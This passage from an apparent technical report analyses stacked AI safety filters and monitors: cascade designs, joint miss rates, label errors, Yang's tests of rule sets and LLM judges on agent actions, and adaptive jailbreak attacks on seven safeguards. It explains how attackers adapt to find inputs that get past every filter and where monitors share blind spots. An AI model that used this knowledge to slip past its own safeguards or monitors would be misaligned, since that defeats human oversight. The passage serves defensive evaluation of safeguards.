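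The two losses train filters differently. Suppose two filters score a harmful input at 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, and with κ = 1, a small increase in either score reduces the loss by the same amount. With the joint-miss loss, P = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and a small increase in the first score reduces P nine times as much as the same increase in the second. Training therefore does little to improve the second filter on inputs that the first already catches. If both scores are low, training strongly pushes both filters to improve. The joint-miss loss is a gradual version of training on earlier misses, because it weights each harmful input by the probability that every other filter misses it.

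Negative correlation learning rewards members for disagreeing even on harmless inputs, where any disagreement is a false alarm under the OR-rule. The joint-miss loss does not reward this disagreement, but a low P in training does not guarantee a low joint miss rate in use, because real filters compare scores with thresholds instead of flagging at random.

### When both filters must flag

An escalation cascade lets a harmful input through if either filter misses it. Adding p₁ and p₂ counts the inputs that both would miss twice, so

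overall miss rate = p₁ + p₂ − P(both miss)

p₂ is the second filter's miss rate on all harmful inputs, including those that never reach it in use. The overall miss rate is at least the larger of p₁ and p₂. The table gives the results for two filters that each miss 10% of harmful inputs.

| Misses of the two filters | Both miss | Veto cascade | Escalation cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 1% | 19% |
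| φ = 0.3 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 16.3% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Correlated misses harm the veto cascade and help the escalation cascade. With each additional shared miss, one more input escapes the veto cascade and one fewer escapes the escalation cascade, because two misses now fall on the same input.

For false alarms, the effects are reversed. With f₁ and f₂ as the filters' false alarm rates and u and v as their false-alarm indicators, the escalation cascade's false alarm rate is

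f₁f₂ + Cov(u, v)

while the veto cascade's is f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ − Cov(u, v), as under the OR-rule. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, uses equivalent formulas for both designs. The ideal pair for an escalation cascade would miss the same harmful inputs but raise false alarms on different harmless ones.

False alarms often coincide too. Fanshawe and colleagues analyse a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice. Of 1,299 patients without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second time. Requiring two positive results reduced the false alarms to 63, but 11 would be expected if the two results were independent. Accepting either result as positive gave 177 false alarms, fewer than the 229 expected under independence.

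### Why operators accept more misses

Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. Each of two filters misses 10% of harmful inputs and flags 1% of harmless ones, and all their errors are independent.

| | One filter | Veto cascade | Escalation cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs missed | 100 | 10 | 190 |
| Harmless inputs blocked | 9,990 | 19,880 | 100 |
| Share of blocked inputs that are harmful | 8% | 5% | 89% |
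| Inputs the second filter examines | – | 989,110 | 10,890 |

The escalation cascade misses 19 times as many harmful inputs as the veto cascade, but it blocks about 1/200 as many harmless ones and runs the second filter on about 1% of the traffic. The second filter can therefore be one that is too slow or compute-intensive to run on every input. For example, OpenAI describes its reasoning-based classifier as potentially slow and compute-intensive in *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*.

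Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, make the same calculation for Covid-19 tests. They model a rapid test followed by a laboratory test in a population where 0.05% are infected. Retesting only the people who test positive on the rapid test requires 3,034 laboratory tests per 100,000 people, whereas retesting those who test negative would require about 97,000.

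The high share of correct blocks depends on the filters making independent errors on harmless inputs. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that two judges based on the same model tend to fail on the same inputs. If the second judge repeats the first one's verdicts, the cascade is only as accurate as a single filter and takes longer to run.

Operators can also reduce the extra misses by lowering the thresholds. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores and a false-alarm limit of 1%, two filters with independent false alarms can each flag 10% of harmless inputs, because the cascade blocks only the 1% that both flag. At that threshold, each filter misses 1% of harmful inputs. The table compares the two designs at the same limit, assuming φ stays at 0.3 for misses.

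| False alarms of the two filters | Miss rate of the veto cascade | Miss rate of the escalation cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Identical | 3.7% | 16.3% |

If the two filters' false alarms rarely coincide, the escalation cascade can miss fewer harmful inputs than the veto cascade within the same limit on false alarms. If the false alarms always coincide, the second filter removes none of them, so neither threshold can be lowered.

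The second stage of a cascade cannot recover harmful inputs that the first stage misses, so the first stage needs to miss few. *Escalate or Close* (2026) measured this loss for Jev, a fast model that screens web traffic for attacks. Jev alone flagged 99% of one family of attacks that was absent from its training data. When a first stage that used less compute forwarded only the most suspicious 20% of traffic to Jev, the share fell to 19%, 79% or 97%, depending on the first stage. A first stage therefore needs testing on unfamiliar harmful inputs before it is used in a cascade.

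A variant in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) escalates only inputs whose score is close to the first stage's threshold and lets the first stage decide the rest. Widening this uncertain band uses more compute and lowers the miss rate. Harmful inputs that the first stage passes with scores far from the threshold still get through.

### Anthropic's classifier cascades

Anthropic moved from a veto cascade, with separate classifiers for prompts and answers, to an escalation cascade. Sharma and colleagues reported that the separate classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

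Cunningham and colleagues then built a two-stage cascade in which both classifiers read the answer together with its prompt. The first takes about a third as much compute to run as the second and sends it about 10% of traffic. As a fraction of the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic, the first stage would therefore use about 0.33 and the second about 0.10, which agrees with the reported 77% share for the first stage. The cascade blocks only content that both classifiers flag, so its overall miss rate is p₁ + p₂ − P(both miss) and its false alarm rate is f₁f₂ + Cov(u, v). Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which keeps p₁ small and the overall miss rate close to p₂.

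The final system replaces the first classifier with the linear probe, whose score also counts in the final decision through the weighted average described earlier. The escalation formula still fits if p₂ refers to the averaged score instead of the second classifier alone. A low probe score also lowers the average, so the two stages probably share many misses, which reduces the overall miss rate for given p₁ and p₂.

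| System | Computing cost relative to the separate classifiers | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then averaged score | 3.5% | 0.050% |

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the work, puts the final system's cost at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0 and reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The table suggests a smaller improvement, since the comparable older system had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The cascade produced only part of the 5.4-fold cost reduction between the second and third rows, since Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to the newer second-stage classifier alone.

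Their tests gave mixed evidence on whether the two-stage cascade was easier to get past than the single classifier. Testers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, almost exactly the same rate as for the single classifier, but they took less time to find each one, 33 hours on average. The cascade also used newer models, and five vulnerabilities are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Vulnerabilities per attempt are not miss rates, so they cannot be used as p₁ or p₂ in the formula.

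Published miss rates may not fit the formula. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card reports a recall of 96.0% for a first-stage topic classifier and 83.8% for the reasoning monitor behind it. If the stages' errors were independent, miss rates of 4.0% and 16.2% would give an overall miss rate of 19.6%. However, the classifier's figure is for all biology-related content, most of which may be harmless, while the monitor's comes from deliberately difficult examples, including some that an earlier version had missed. Estimating the cascade's miss rate requires both stages' verdicts on the same harmful inputs.

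## Estimating joint misses from test data

When every filter in a stack has judged the same harmful inputs, a tester can count the inputs that all of them missed. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards and likewise scored each one on the prompts written to defeat the others. A good stack has few joint misses, so the estimate is imprecise, and a few wrong labels can distort it badly.

### How many inputs a low rate requires

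Suppose a stack jointly misses a share j of harmful inputs. It catches all of n independent test inputs with probability (1 − j)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate compatible with a clean result is the j for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − j)ⁿ = 0.05, so j = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 560 inputs, j is 0.53%, so a tester who finds no joint misses in 560 harmful inputs can't rule out a rate of about one in 200. The limit is roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This approximation is known as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends it for trials in which no patient had a certain side effect, and warns that such a trial does not show that the drug never causes that effect.

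Even one or two joint misses raise the limit considerably:

| Joint misses found | Upper limit with 560 inputs | Inputs needed for an upper limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53% | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.84% | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 1.12% | about 6,300 |

A stack also needs a true joint miss rate well below 0.1% to have a good chance of passing the test in the first row. At exactly 0.1%, it gets through 3,000 inputs without a joint miss only 5% of the time. At 0.01%, it still fails about a quarter of the time.

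These numbers assume that the inputs are independent. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) attaches the same condition to similar calculations for AI safety benchmarks. Suppose a tester produces 3,000 inputs by rewording 100 harmful requests in 30 ways each. If the filters treat all versions of a request alike, the test is equivalent to one with 100 independent inputs, and finding no joint misses gives an upper bound of 3% on the joint miss rate instead of 0.1%.

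Kaur also asks how far a clean result should shift someone's belief between two possible rates. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it is very weak evidence for the lower rate. A single failure in those 520 prompts is 1.54 times as likely under the higher rate. A clean result would have to cover about 4,600 prompts to favour the lower rate by a factor of ten, according to Kaur's formula.

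Multiplying the filters' separate miss rates takes fewer test inputs than measuring joint misses directly, but it assumes that the filters miss independently, and the separate rates provide no evidence for that. With 560 inputs, a tester can estimate a 10% miss rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Multiplying three such estimates gives a joint miss rate of 0.1%, whereas testing that figure directly takes 3,000 harmful inputs without a joint miss. For five filters, multiplication predicts 0.001%, and a direct test would need about 300,000.

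### Mislabelled inputs

Label errors become more important as filters improve. Suppose a share e of the inputs labelled harmful are in fact harmless, and the stack passes a share s of harmless inputs. These correct passes look like joint misses, so

measured joint miss rate = (1 − e) × true joint miss rate + e × s

If 1% of 3,000 inputs labelled harmful are actually harmless, a stack that correctly passes 98% of harmless inputs will produce about 29 false joint misses. If its true joint miss rate is 0.1%, it will also miss about 3 of the 2,970 harmful inputs. The measured rate is then about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. A stack that missed no harmful inputs would still have a measured rate of about 1.0%.

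Label errors also make independent filters look correlated. The table is for two hypothetical filters with independent errors, a false alarm rate of 1% each, and the same labelling error rate of 1%.

| True miss rate of each filter | True joint miss rate | Measured joint miss rate | Measured φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2.0% | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.99% | 0.49 |

In the bottom row, the true φ is zero, and the measured correlation comes entirely from labelling errors. A harmless input mislabelled as harmful looks like a shared blind spot, because any good filter passes it. A developer could respond by looking for a second filter that differs more from the first, even though the existing one already works independently of it.

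A labelling error rate of 1% would be low for a public safety benchmark. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviews its open classifier's apparent errors on such benchmarks and concludes that 77% of the misses were harmless items labelled harmful, while only 3% of the false alarms were due to wrong labels. Developers checking their own filter have a reason to blame the labels, but other papers also report labelling problems. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), human annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset. They agreed with the original label on 72.5% of prompts, changed 12.3% from harmful to safe and changed 15.2% from safe to harmful. Some of these changes are probably differences of opinion, since the annotators could mark a judgement as uncertain. *GLiGuard* (2026) also attributes a substantial share of its classifier's apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably wrong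 labels.

Reviewers can remove false joint misses by checking only the inputs that every filter passed, which in the example means 32 inputs instead of 3,000. This check doesn't catch harmful inputs that annotators labelled harmless, because the tester never counts those. Filters may also be more likely to miss these inputs. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that HarmBench annotators often overlooked violations hidden behind a professional persona. In *Paved with True Intents*, labels changed from safe to harmful more often for adversarial prompts (18.7%) than for other prompts (7.0%).

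Dropping every input with a disputed label makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes borderline cases, on which filters may be more likely to fail together.

### If the labels exist, why measure disagreement?

Anyone who has labels and all the filters' verdicts can count the stack's errors directly, which is a serious objection to measuring diversity at all. Kuncheva and Whitaker raised it for classifier ensembles, writing that diversity measures "should not be a replacement" for estimating the accuracy of the team. They compared ten diversity measures with the gain from majority voting over the best single classifier, using 14,700 teams of three classifiers for diagnosing breast tumours. None of the rank correlations exceeded 0.38 in absolute value. In their later experiments, the best predictor of majority-vote accuracy was often the double-fault measure, which is the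 closest of the measures to a plain count of errors.

Tang, Suganthan and Yao give a theoretical reason for such weak results in *An analysis of diversity measures* (2006). They show that six common measures depend only on the members' average accuracy and on the sum, over all inputs, of the squared number of members that get each input wrong. That sum is proportional to the squared error of the averaged verdict, which was the same for the three invented stacks with zero pairwise covariance. All six measures therefore rate those stacks as equally diverse, although their joint miss rates are 0, 0.1% and 1%.

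Didaci and colleagues extend the objection to exact decompositions like their own, whose diversity term can't be computed without already knowing the ensemble's errors. They conclude that such terms seem only "descriptive". They make a partial exception for ambiguity, which can be computed without labels.

The objection is right about certification. If a tester calculates the joint miss rate from the average miss rate and the disagreement rate on the same inputs, the result is identical to the direct count and has the same sampling error, so 560 inputs can't give the precision of 3,000.

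A decomposition can still help with diagnosis, because a joint miss count does not show why the misses coincide. If two filters jointly miss 5% of harmful inputs, each might miss about 22% with independent errors, or both might miss the same 5%. In the first case, a developer can reduce joint misses by improving either filter, even if their errors stay independent. In the second, one filter is redundant, and the stack will improve only if one of them starts to catch inputs that both now miss.

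Diversity may also help developers choose filters when the test set is small. In *An empirical investigation on the use of diversity*, Ahmed, Didaci and colleagues selected ensemble members from a larger pool and found further evidence against using diversity alone, but combining it with measured accuracy helped when there were few validation examples. The later *Using diversity for classifier ensemble pruning* (2017) reports advantages over accuracy alone in experiments on 37 datasets. The earlier study used majority voting, so its result may not carry over to the OR-rule. A similar benefit is still plausible, because all four filters in a stack might share only one or two misses in a test while each pair shares twenty or more. The pairwise counts are therefore less noisy, although they can't determine the joint rate.

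### Yang's test of rules and language models

Yang provides the most detailed data for this estimate. The test covers 1,119 actions proposed by AI agents, written and labelled in advance. Of these, 560 should be blocked, 379 should be allowed and 180 deserve only a warning. Only the 560 count toward misses.

One layer is the set of 174 text patterns, or rules. The other four are language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Every layer returns one of four verdicts, "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", and "review" refers the action to a human. Yang hid the written description of each action from the judges because the descriptions of 126 of the 560 harmful actions contained a word that revealed the threat. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the filters.

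The two pairs compared at the start of this account of stacked filters have the following counts. "Review" counts as a catch here.

| Pair | Both miss | Only the first misses | Only the second misses | Neither misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 30 | 30 | 471 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 68 | 52 | 433 |

Of 560 actions, Haiku and Opus each miss 59 (10.5%) and disagree on 60 (10.7%). The disagreement identity gives a joint miss rate of 10.5% − ½ × 10.7% = 5.2%, which matches the 29 joint misses in the data. In the covariance form, the product of the miss rates is 1.1% and φ is 0.43, so the joint miss rate is 1.1% + 0.43 × 9.4% = 5.2%. Independent errors would produce about 6 joint misses, and the covariance accounts for the other 23.

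The rules miss 75 actions, or 13.4%. The rules and Opus have an average miss rate of 12.0% and disagree on 21.4% of the actions, so they both miss 12.0% − ½ × 21.4% = 1.3%, or 7 actions. Multiplying their miss rates gives 1.4%, or 8 actions, and φ is −0.02. The rules catch 52 of the 59 actions that Opus misses, while Haiku catches only 30, even though Haiku is more accurate than the rules on its own.

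The same data are much better for comparing these designs than for certifying either of them. Both pairs include Opus, so they can be compared action by action. At most 7 actions escape all three layers. The case least favourable to the rules is that none do, and then 29 actions get past only the pair of judges and 7 get past only the pair with the rules. Even then, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 1 in 3,000 if the designs were equally good. But the 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate of the rules and Opus runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%. An operator could confidently prefer pairing Opus with the rules on actions like these but could not claim a joint miss rate below 1%.

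### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang's main measure expresses a joint miss rate as a number of independent filters. Let g be the geometric mean of the stack's miss rates, which for n filters is the nth root of their product. If m independent filters each missed a share g of harmful inputs, their joint miss rate would be gᵐ. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate and solving for m gives

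multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Two filters with independent errors have a value of exactly 2. For Haiku and Opus, the value is ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = 1.32, so the second judge adds about a third of what an independent one would on this scale. For the rules and Opus, the value is 2.06, slightly above 2 because they share fewer misses than they would if their errors were independent.

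The lowest possible value, or floor, is not always 1. Since the joint miss rate cannot exceed the lowest individual miss rate,

floor = ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(g)

If two filters miss 10% and 1%, g is 3.2% and the floor is 1.33. At a value of 1.33, the weaker filter adds nothing, even though the number looks like a third of an extra layer. Each value should therefore be reported with its floor.

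Yang calculates the results under two definitions of a miss. The table uses the strict one, under which "review" counts as a miss because the filter itself has not stopped the action.

| Stack | Joint misses out of 560 | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 27–53 | 1.22–1.44 | 1.02–1.17 |
| Rules and one judge (four pairs) | 7–14 | 1.86–2.09 | 1.01–1.09 |
| Four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
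| Rules and four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

Under this definition, the rules combined with any one judge let through fewer harmful actions than all four judges together. The median φ is 0.43 between two judges and 0.01 between a judge and the rules. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Yang added a DeepSeek model on two of the three sets of actions. Its pairs with the other judges scored 1.26 to 1.34, compared with 1.83 for its pair with the rules.

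All five layers together miss only 2 actions, so the confidence interval for their joint miss rate is wide, from about 0.04% to 1.3%. Multiplying the layers' individual miss rates predicts a joint rate of 0.004%, or 0.02 actions. Even with a very different kind of filter in the stack, the measured rate is about 90 times the prediction.

Multiplication-equivalent layers measure independence, so a high value does not mean the stack is safe. Two independent filters that each miss half of harmful inputs score 2 but jointly miss 25%, while two filters that each miss 5% and jointly miss 1% score only 1.54. The value also varies with the individual miss rates when φ is fixed. With a φ of 0.3, two filters score 1.43 if each misses 10% and 1.26 if each misses 1%. An operator who wants to know how many harmful inputs get through should therefore look at the joint miss rate first.

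### A rule update that did not improve the stack

Yang also tested an update that added rules for cloud services. Under the strict definition, it cut the rules' own misses from 78 to 62 of the 560 actions, or about 20%. To measure the update's effect on a stack, Yang counted the harmful actions that each of the four possible groups of three judges let through. The four counts added up to 98, with an action counted once for every group that missed it.

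| Addition to each group of three judges | Its own miss rate | Catches among the 98 |
|---|---|---|
| The fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| Original rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Updated rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| A simple blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The updated rules caught the same 86 as before. They caught 15 more on the set of actions where the update had most of its effect, but each of the four judges already caught all 15. The update could still help someone who runs the rules alone or beside a weaker judge. It did not improve these stacks, though, and a developer who looked only at the rules' own miss rate would have wrongly reported progress. A developer could make the opposite mistake with the blocklist, which looks worthless because it misses 86% of harmful actions but still caught some that three judges had missed.

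The update also shows why multiplication-equivalent layers are a poor target for development. On that same set of actions, the rules and GPT-5.5 jointly missed 7 actions both before and after the update, but their score fell from 1.96 to 1.71. The score fell because the rules missed fewer actions after the update, so the same 7 joint misses made up a larger share of the rules' misses. A developer trying to maximise the score might reject an update that did not raise the stack's miss rate.

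### How far the results extend

The rules had an advantage on much of the test set, which combines three sets of actions. Yang's earlier reports introduced these sets and the rules. One set was used to tune the rules, and developers added rules after finding gaps with another. The rules miss about 6% of harmful actions on each of these two sets. On the third, external set, which covers cloud services and other areas the original rules do not target, they miss 46 of 87 harmful actions, or 52.9%. A filter with that miss rate lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if their misses are independent.

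Yang withdrew an early conclusion for this reason. Under the strict definition, stacks of rules and a judge beat stacks of two judges in all 12 comparisons on the largest set, but in only 1 of 12 on the external set. The advantage in the pooled data therefore depends on rules that suit the actions. On a further 558 risky commands from another research team, every layer missed most cases. Pairs with the rules were only 43–49% of the way from the floor to independence, and pairs of judges were 11–19% of the way.

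A φ near zero also does not establish independence. The odds ratio compares the odds that one filter misses an action when the other misses it with the odds when the other catches it, and it equals 1 if the filters are independent. Before collecting the final verdicts from the Claude judges, Yang set the criterion that the ratio's confidence interval must lie between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs that included the rules met this criterion after correction for multiple tests. For the rules and Opus, the interval ran from 0.37 to 1.79. Three of the four pairs had so few joint misses that the interval would have been too wide even if the measured ratio had been exactly 1.

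A second criterion, that φ be below 0.30, was too weak. All four pairs that included the rules met it, but so did the pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose odds ratio was 8.5. Yang had included pairs of judges to check the criterion and rejected it when this pair passed. The data are therefore compatible with independence between the rules and each judge, but also with moderate dependence that would matter for a low target rate.

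It is also unclear why the judges share so many misses. A pair's joint miss rate exceeds the product of its two miss rates, and Yang estimated how much of this excess was explained by the difficulty of the actions, graded by how many layers outside the pair missed each one. With the other two judges as graders, difficulty explained 53.9% of the excess if "review" counted as a catch and 61.8% if it counted as a miss. Adding the rules as a third grader reduced these shares to 31.8% and 48.1%. The rules' misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for language models, so including them makes the grades less informative.

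The remainder is not an estimate of training covariance, because two graders can sort actions into only three levels of difficulty, and actions within a level may still differ greatly. Separating training covariance from these remaining differences in difficulty would require retraining the judges many times on fresh data, but Yang had only one finished version of each at a time. Yang also checked whether disguised commands, such as encoded ones, caused the shared misses. Pairs of judges jointly missed disguised commands less often than other actions of similar difficulty, although the comparison for the clearest disguises was based on at most three joint misses per pair.

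### Counting referrals and recording versions

The verdict "review" had a large effect on the conclusions because GPT-5.5 gave it for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more than any other layer. Changing how it counted reversed five of them:

| Finding | "Review" counts as a catch | "Review" counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its φ with the other judges | 0.15–0.25 | at least 0.33 |
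| Actions it adds to the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Comparisons in which rules and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Equivalent layers in its pairs with other judges | 1.40–1.57 | 1.34–1.44 |

GPT-5.5 looks like the most accurate and most independent judge in the first column, but an ordinary one in the second. The column to use depends on what happens after a referral, and Yang had no data on human reviewers. The four judges' joint misses rise from 5 to 19 between the two definitions, so the reviewer alone decides whether the other 14 actions get through. If the reviewer wrongly approves a fifth of those 14, about 8 actions get through in total. An operator who relies on referrals should therefore treat the reviewer as another filter and test it on the actions that reach the reviewer.

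A tester also needs to record which model produced each verdict. Yang requested Opus 5 for all 112 batches of actions, but the older Opus 4.8 processed 50 of them, and for 36 of those, only a field in the log showed the switch. The switch affected 79% of the harmful actions in the external set and 32% of those in the set used for tuning the rules, so comparing the two sets also partly compared the two models.

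When Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of the Claude models, the individual miss rates changed considerably. Counting "review" as a catch, Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 harmful actions, compared with 95 for Sonnet 5, but raised 76 false alarms on the 379 harmless actions, compared with 4. Under the strict definition, pairs that included the rules still scored higher than pairs of judges, at 1.88–2.18 equivalent layers compared with 1.20–1.37. The finding that the rules add more than another judge of the same kind is therefore more robust than any one miss rate.

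## Fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

Nobody rewrote Yang's 560 harmful actions to get them past the filters. Yang's results, like all the covariances so far, are averages over a distribution of harmful inputs. An attacker who learns from refusals changes that distribution, which changes the averages even if the filters stay the same.

### An average over inputs that the attacker chooses

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply the theory of independently written programs to intrusion detectors, which look for attacks on a computer network. If two detectors miss any given attack independently,

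joint miss rate = the sum over all attacks x of P(x) × θ₁(x) × θ₂(x)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the detectors' difficulty functions, and P(x) is the probability that the next attack is x. A developer can lower θ₁ and θ₂ through better training, but the mix of attacks is "under the control of attackers".

An invented example with four harmful inputs shows how much this matters.

| Harmful input | Share of the test set | Filter A | Filter B |
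|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | flags | flags |
| 2 | 9% | passes | flags |
| 3 | 9% | flags | passes |
| 4 | 1% | passes | passes |

Each filter misses 10% of the test set, and 1% of it gets past both. That is the product of the two rates, so φ is zero. But an attacker who tries the inputs one by one finds input 4 by the fourth attempt. If the attacker then sends only input 4, the joint miss rate on that traffic is 100%.

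Suppose 100 of the next 1,000 harmful inputs come from this attacker and the other 900 still follow the test distribution. Each filter now misses 90 + 100 = 190 inputs, and both miss the same 9 + 100 = 109. The joint miss rate has risen from 1% to 10.9%, while multiplying the two filters' miss rates gives only 3.6%, and φ has risen from 0 to 0.47. Neither filter has changed, but an operator might conclude from these figures that they had become more alike.

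With more than four possible inputs, the search takes longer. An attacker who draws inputs at random from the test distribution has a 63% chance of getting one past both filters within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300. Learning from refusals can shorten the search. A low joint miss rate therefore delays the first success but doesn't limit how often the attacker can repeat it. Littlewood and Strigini likewise note that intruders may exploit a security hole intensively until someone fixes it.

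They recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack. The overall joint miss rate is a weighted average of the rates for each type, so changing the mix of attacks cannot push it above the rate for the worst type. That limit holds only while the inputs within each type stay the same. Differences between types can be large. In Yang's data, φ for GPT-5.5 and Opus was −0.03, 0.27 and 1.00 on the three sets of actions, although GPT-5.5 missed only eight actions in total.

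Joint misses also depend on which filters an attacker targets. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, examined 49 inputs that got past one classifier after an attack aimed at it. A second classifier, which the attack did not target, flagged 37 of them. In a test of a different pair, the attack targeted both classifiers, and 11 of 20 inputs ended up below both thresholds, although some had started there. The two tests are not directly comparable, but a second filter probably looks much stronger when the attack does not target it.

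### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three things a tester can measure once attackers adapt. In the table, a request is the harmful thing someone wants from the model, and a prompt is one wording of it.

| Quantity | What the tester does | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | attacks each safeguard separately, with different prompts for each | whether the same requests can be got past each safeguard |
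| Shared failure | runs all safeguards on the same prompts | whether they fail on the same prompt |
| Stack failure rate | attacks the assembled stack | what gets through the stack |

The covariance identity applies only to shared failure, because it requires both filters to judge the same input. Separate attacks also give two miss indicators for each request, but from different prompts. Suppose one wording of a request gets past A but not B, and another gets past B but not A. Separate attacks record a miss for each filter, yet neither wording gets past both. A tester can still calculate φ from such records and put it into the formula, but the result is the share of requests that got past both filters in separate attacks, which can be far from the joint miss rate on any set of prompts.

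Shared failure doesn't determine the stack failure rate, because it is measured on prompts from attacks on single safeguards, while someone attacking the stack looks for prompts that get past every safeguard at once. Such prompts may be rare in the tester's collection but easy for an attacker to find, or they may not exist for some requests. The two results can also differ because some cascades include safeguards that change the text.

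### Correlated failures without any safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities for seven safeguards: a guard model, two linear probes, a filter that flags text to which the protected model assigns low probability, the unusual-token filter, an instruction that encourages refusal, and a method that runs several altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. The protected model was Vicuna-7B, which has weak safety training and is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it. They repeated the measurements with Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily.

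Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each safeguard with an automated attack that used knowledge of how the safeguard worked. The aim was to get answers to 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, and they ran every attack three times with different random seeds. They counted a failure only when another language model judged that the output was a harmful answer, so a refusal by the protected model itself also counted as a success for the defence.

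They also attacked Vicuna three times with no safeguard in place. The attack succeeded on about 74% of requests, and the correlations between the successes of different runs were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. No shared weakness of safeguards can explain this, because there were none. Some requests are simply easier to get answered than others. If θ is the probability that the attack succeeds on a request and p is its average, two independent runs have a correlation of

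Var(θ) / (p(1 − p))

This is Eckhardt and Lee's result for independently written programs, with attack runs in place of programs.

The fifteen pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. Only five pairs were above 0.620, by at most 0.026, and the three baseline estimates differed by up to 0.094. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not distinguish the correlation for any pair of safeguards from the correlation between two attacks on the undefended model. Without the baseline, a tester could easily mistake these correlations for strong evidence of shared blind spots.

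They then compared requests of similar difficulty, measuring difficulty by the attack's success rate on the undefended model. This reduced the average correlation among the fifteen pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. In a fitted statistical model, difficulty accounted for 83% of the correlation. A success rate from three runs is a coarse measure, so difficulty probably explains some of the remaining 0.171 too. The same adjustment removed only 34% of the correlation on Llama-2, where the attack succeeded on about 15% of requests. The baseline estimates for Llama-2 ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, too wide a spread for a useful comparison.

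A correlation of 0.6 is far from zero, so the result does not show that the safeguards fail independently. It is also weak evidence of how filters that do reduce attack success would compare, because five of the six safeguards other than the guard model left the attack's success rate within the margin of error of the undefended rate. Two safeguards that change almost nothing both behave nearly like the undefended model, so the correlation between them has to be close to the baseline.

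### Running every safeguard on the same prompts

To measure shared failure, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from one round of attacks on the seven safeguards and the undefended Vicuna. They ran each safeguard on all 800. The last column gives the correlation between harmful answers with the safeguard and harmful answers with no safeguard.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked | Harmful answers | φ with the undefended model |
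|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable-text filter | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Probe, early layer | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Unusual-token filter | 7 | 72.8% | 0.981 |
| Probe, middle layer | 30 | 71.1% | 0.942 |
| Instruction to refuse | 0 | 71.3% | 0.645 |
| Vote over altered copies | 0 | 57.0% | 0.440 |
| Guard model | 786 | 1.4% | 0.071 |

The improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe also have a φ of 1 with each other, because neither blocked anything and both returned whatever the model would have answered without them. The covariance identity correctly gives their joint failure rate as 73.5%, but the correlation does not show that the two mechanisms share a specific weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the undefended model in every such test.

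The control is just as useful for safeguards that block many prompts. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, or 64%, yet its φ with the undefended model was 0.965 because nearly all of those prompts would have failed without it. The unusual-token filter blocked only 295, but its φ fell to 0.520 because many of those prompts would have succeeded without it. An operator who compared the two by block rate would wrongly choose the probe.

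### Attacking the assembled stack

A tester who has attacked each safeguard separately can estimate the stack's failure rate by counting the requests that got past them all. The table compares this estimate with the result of attacking the whole stack.

| Stack | Estimate from separate attacks | Measured | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
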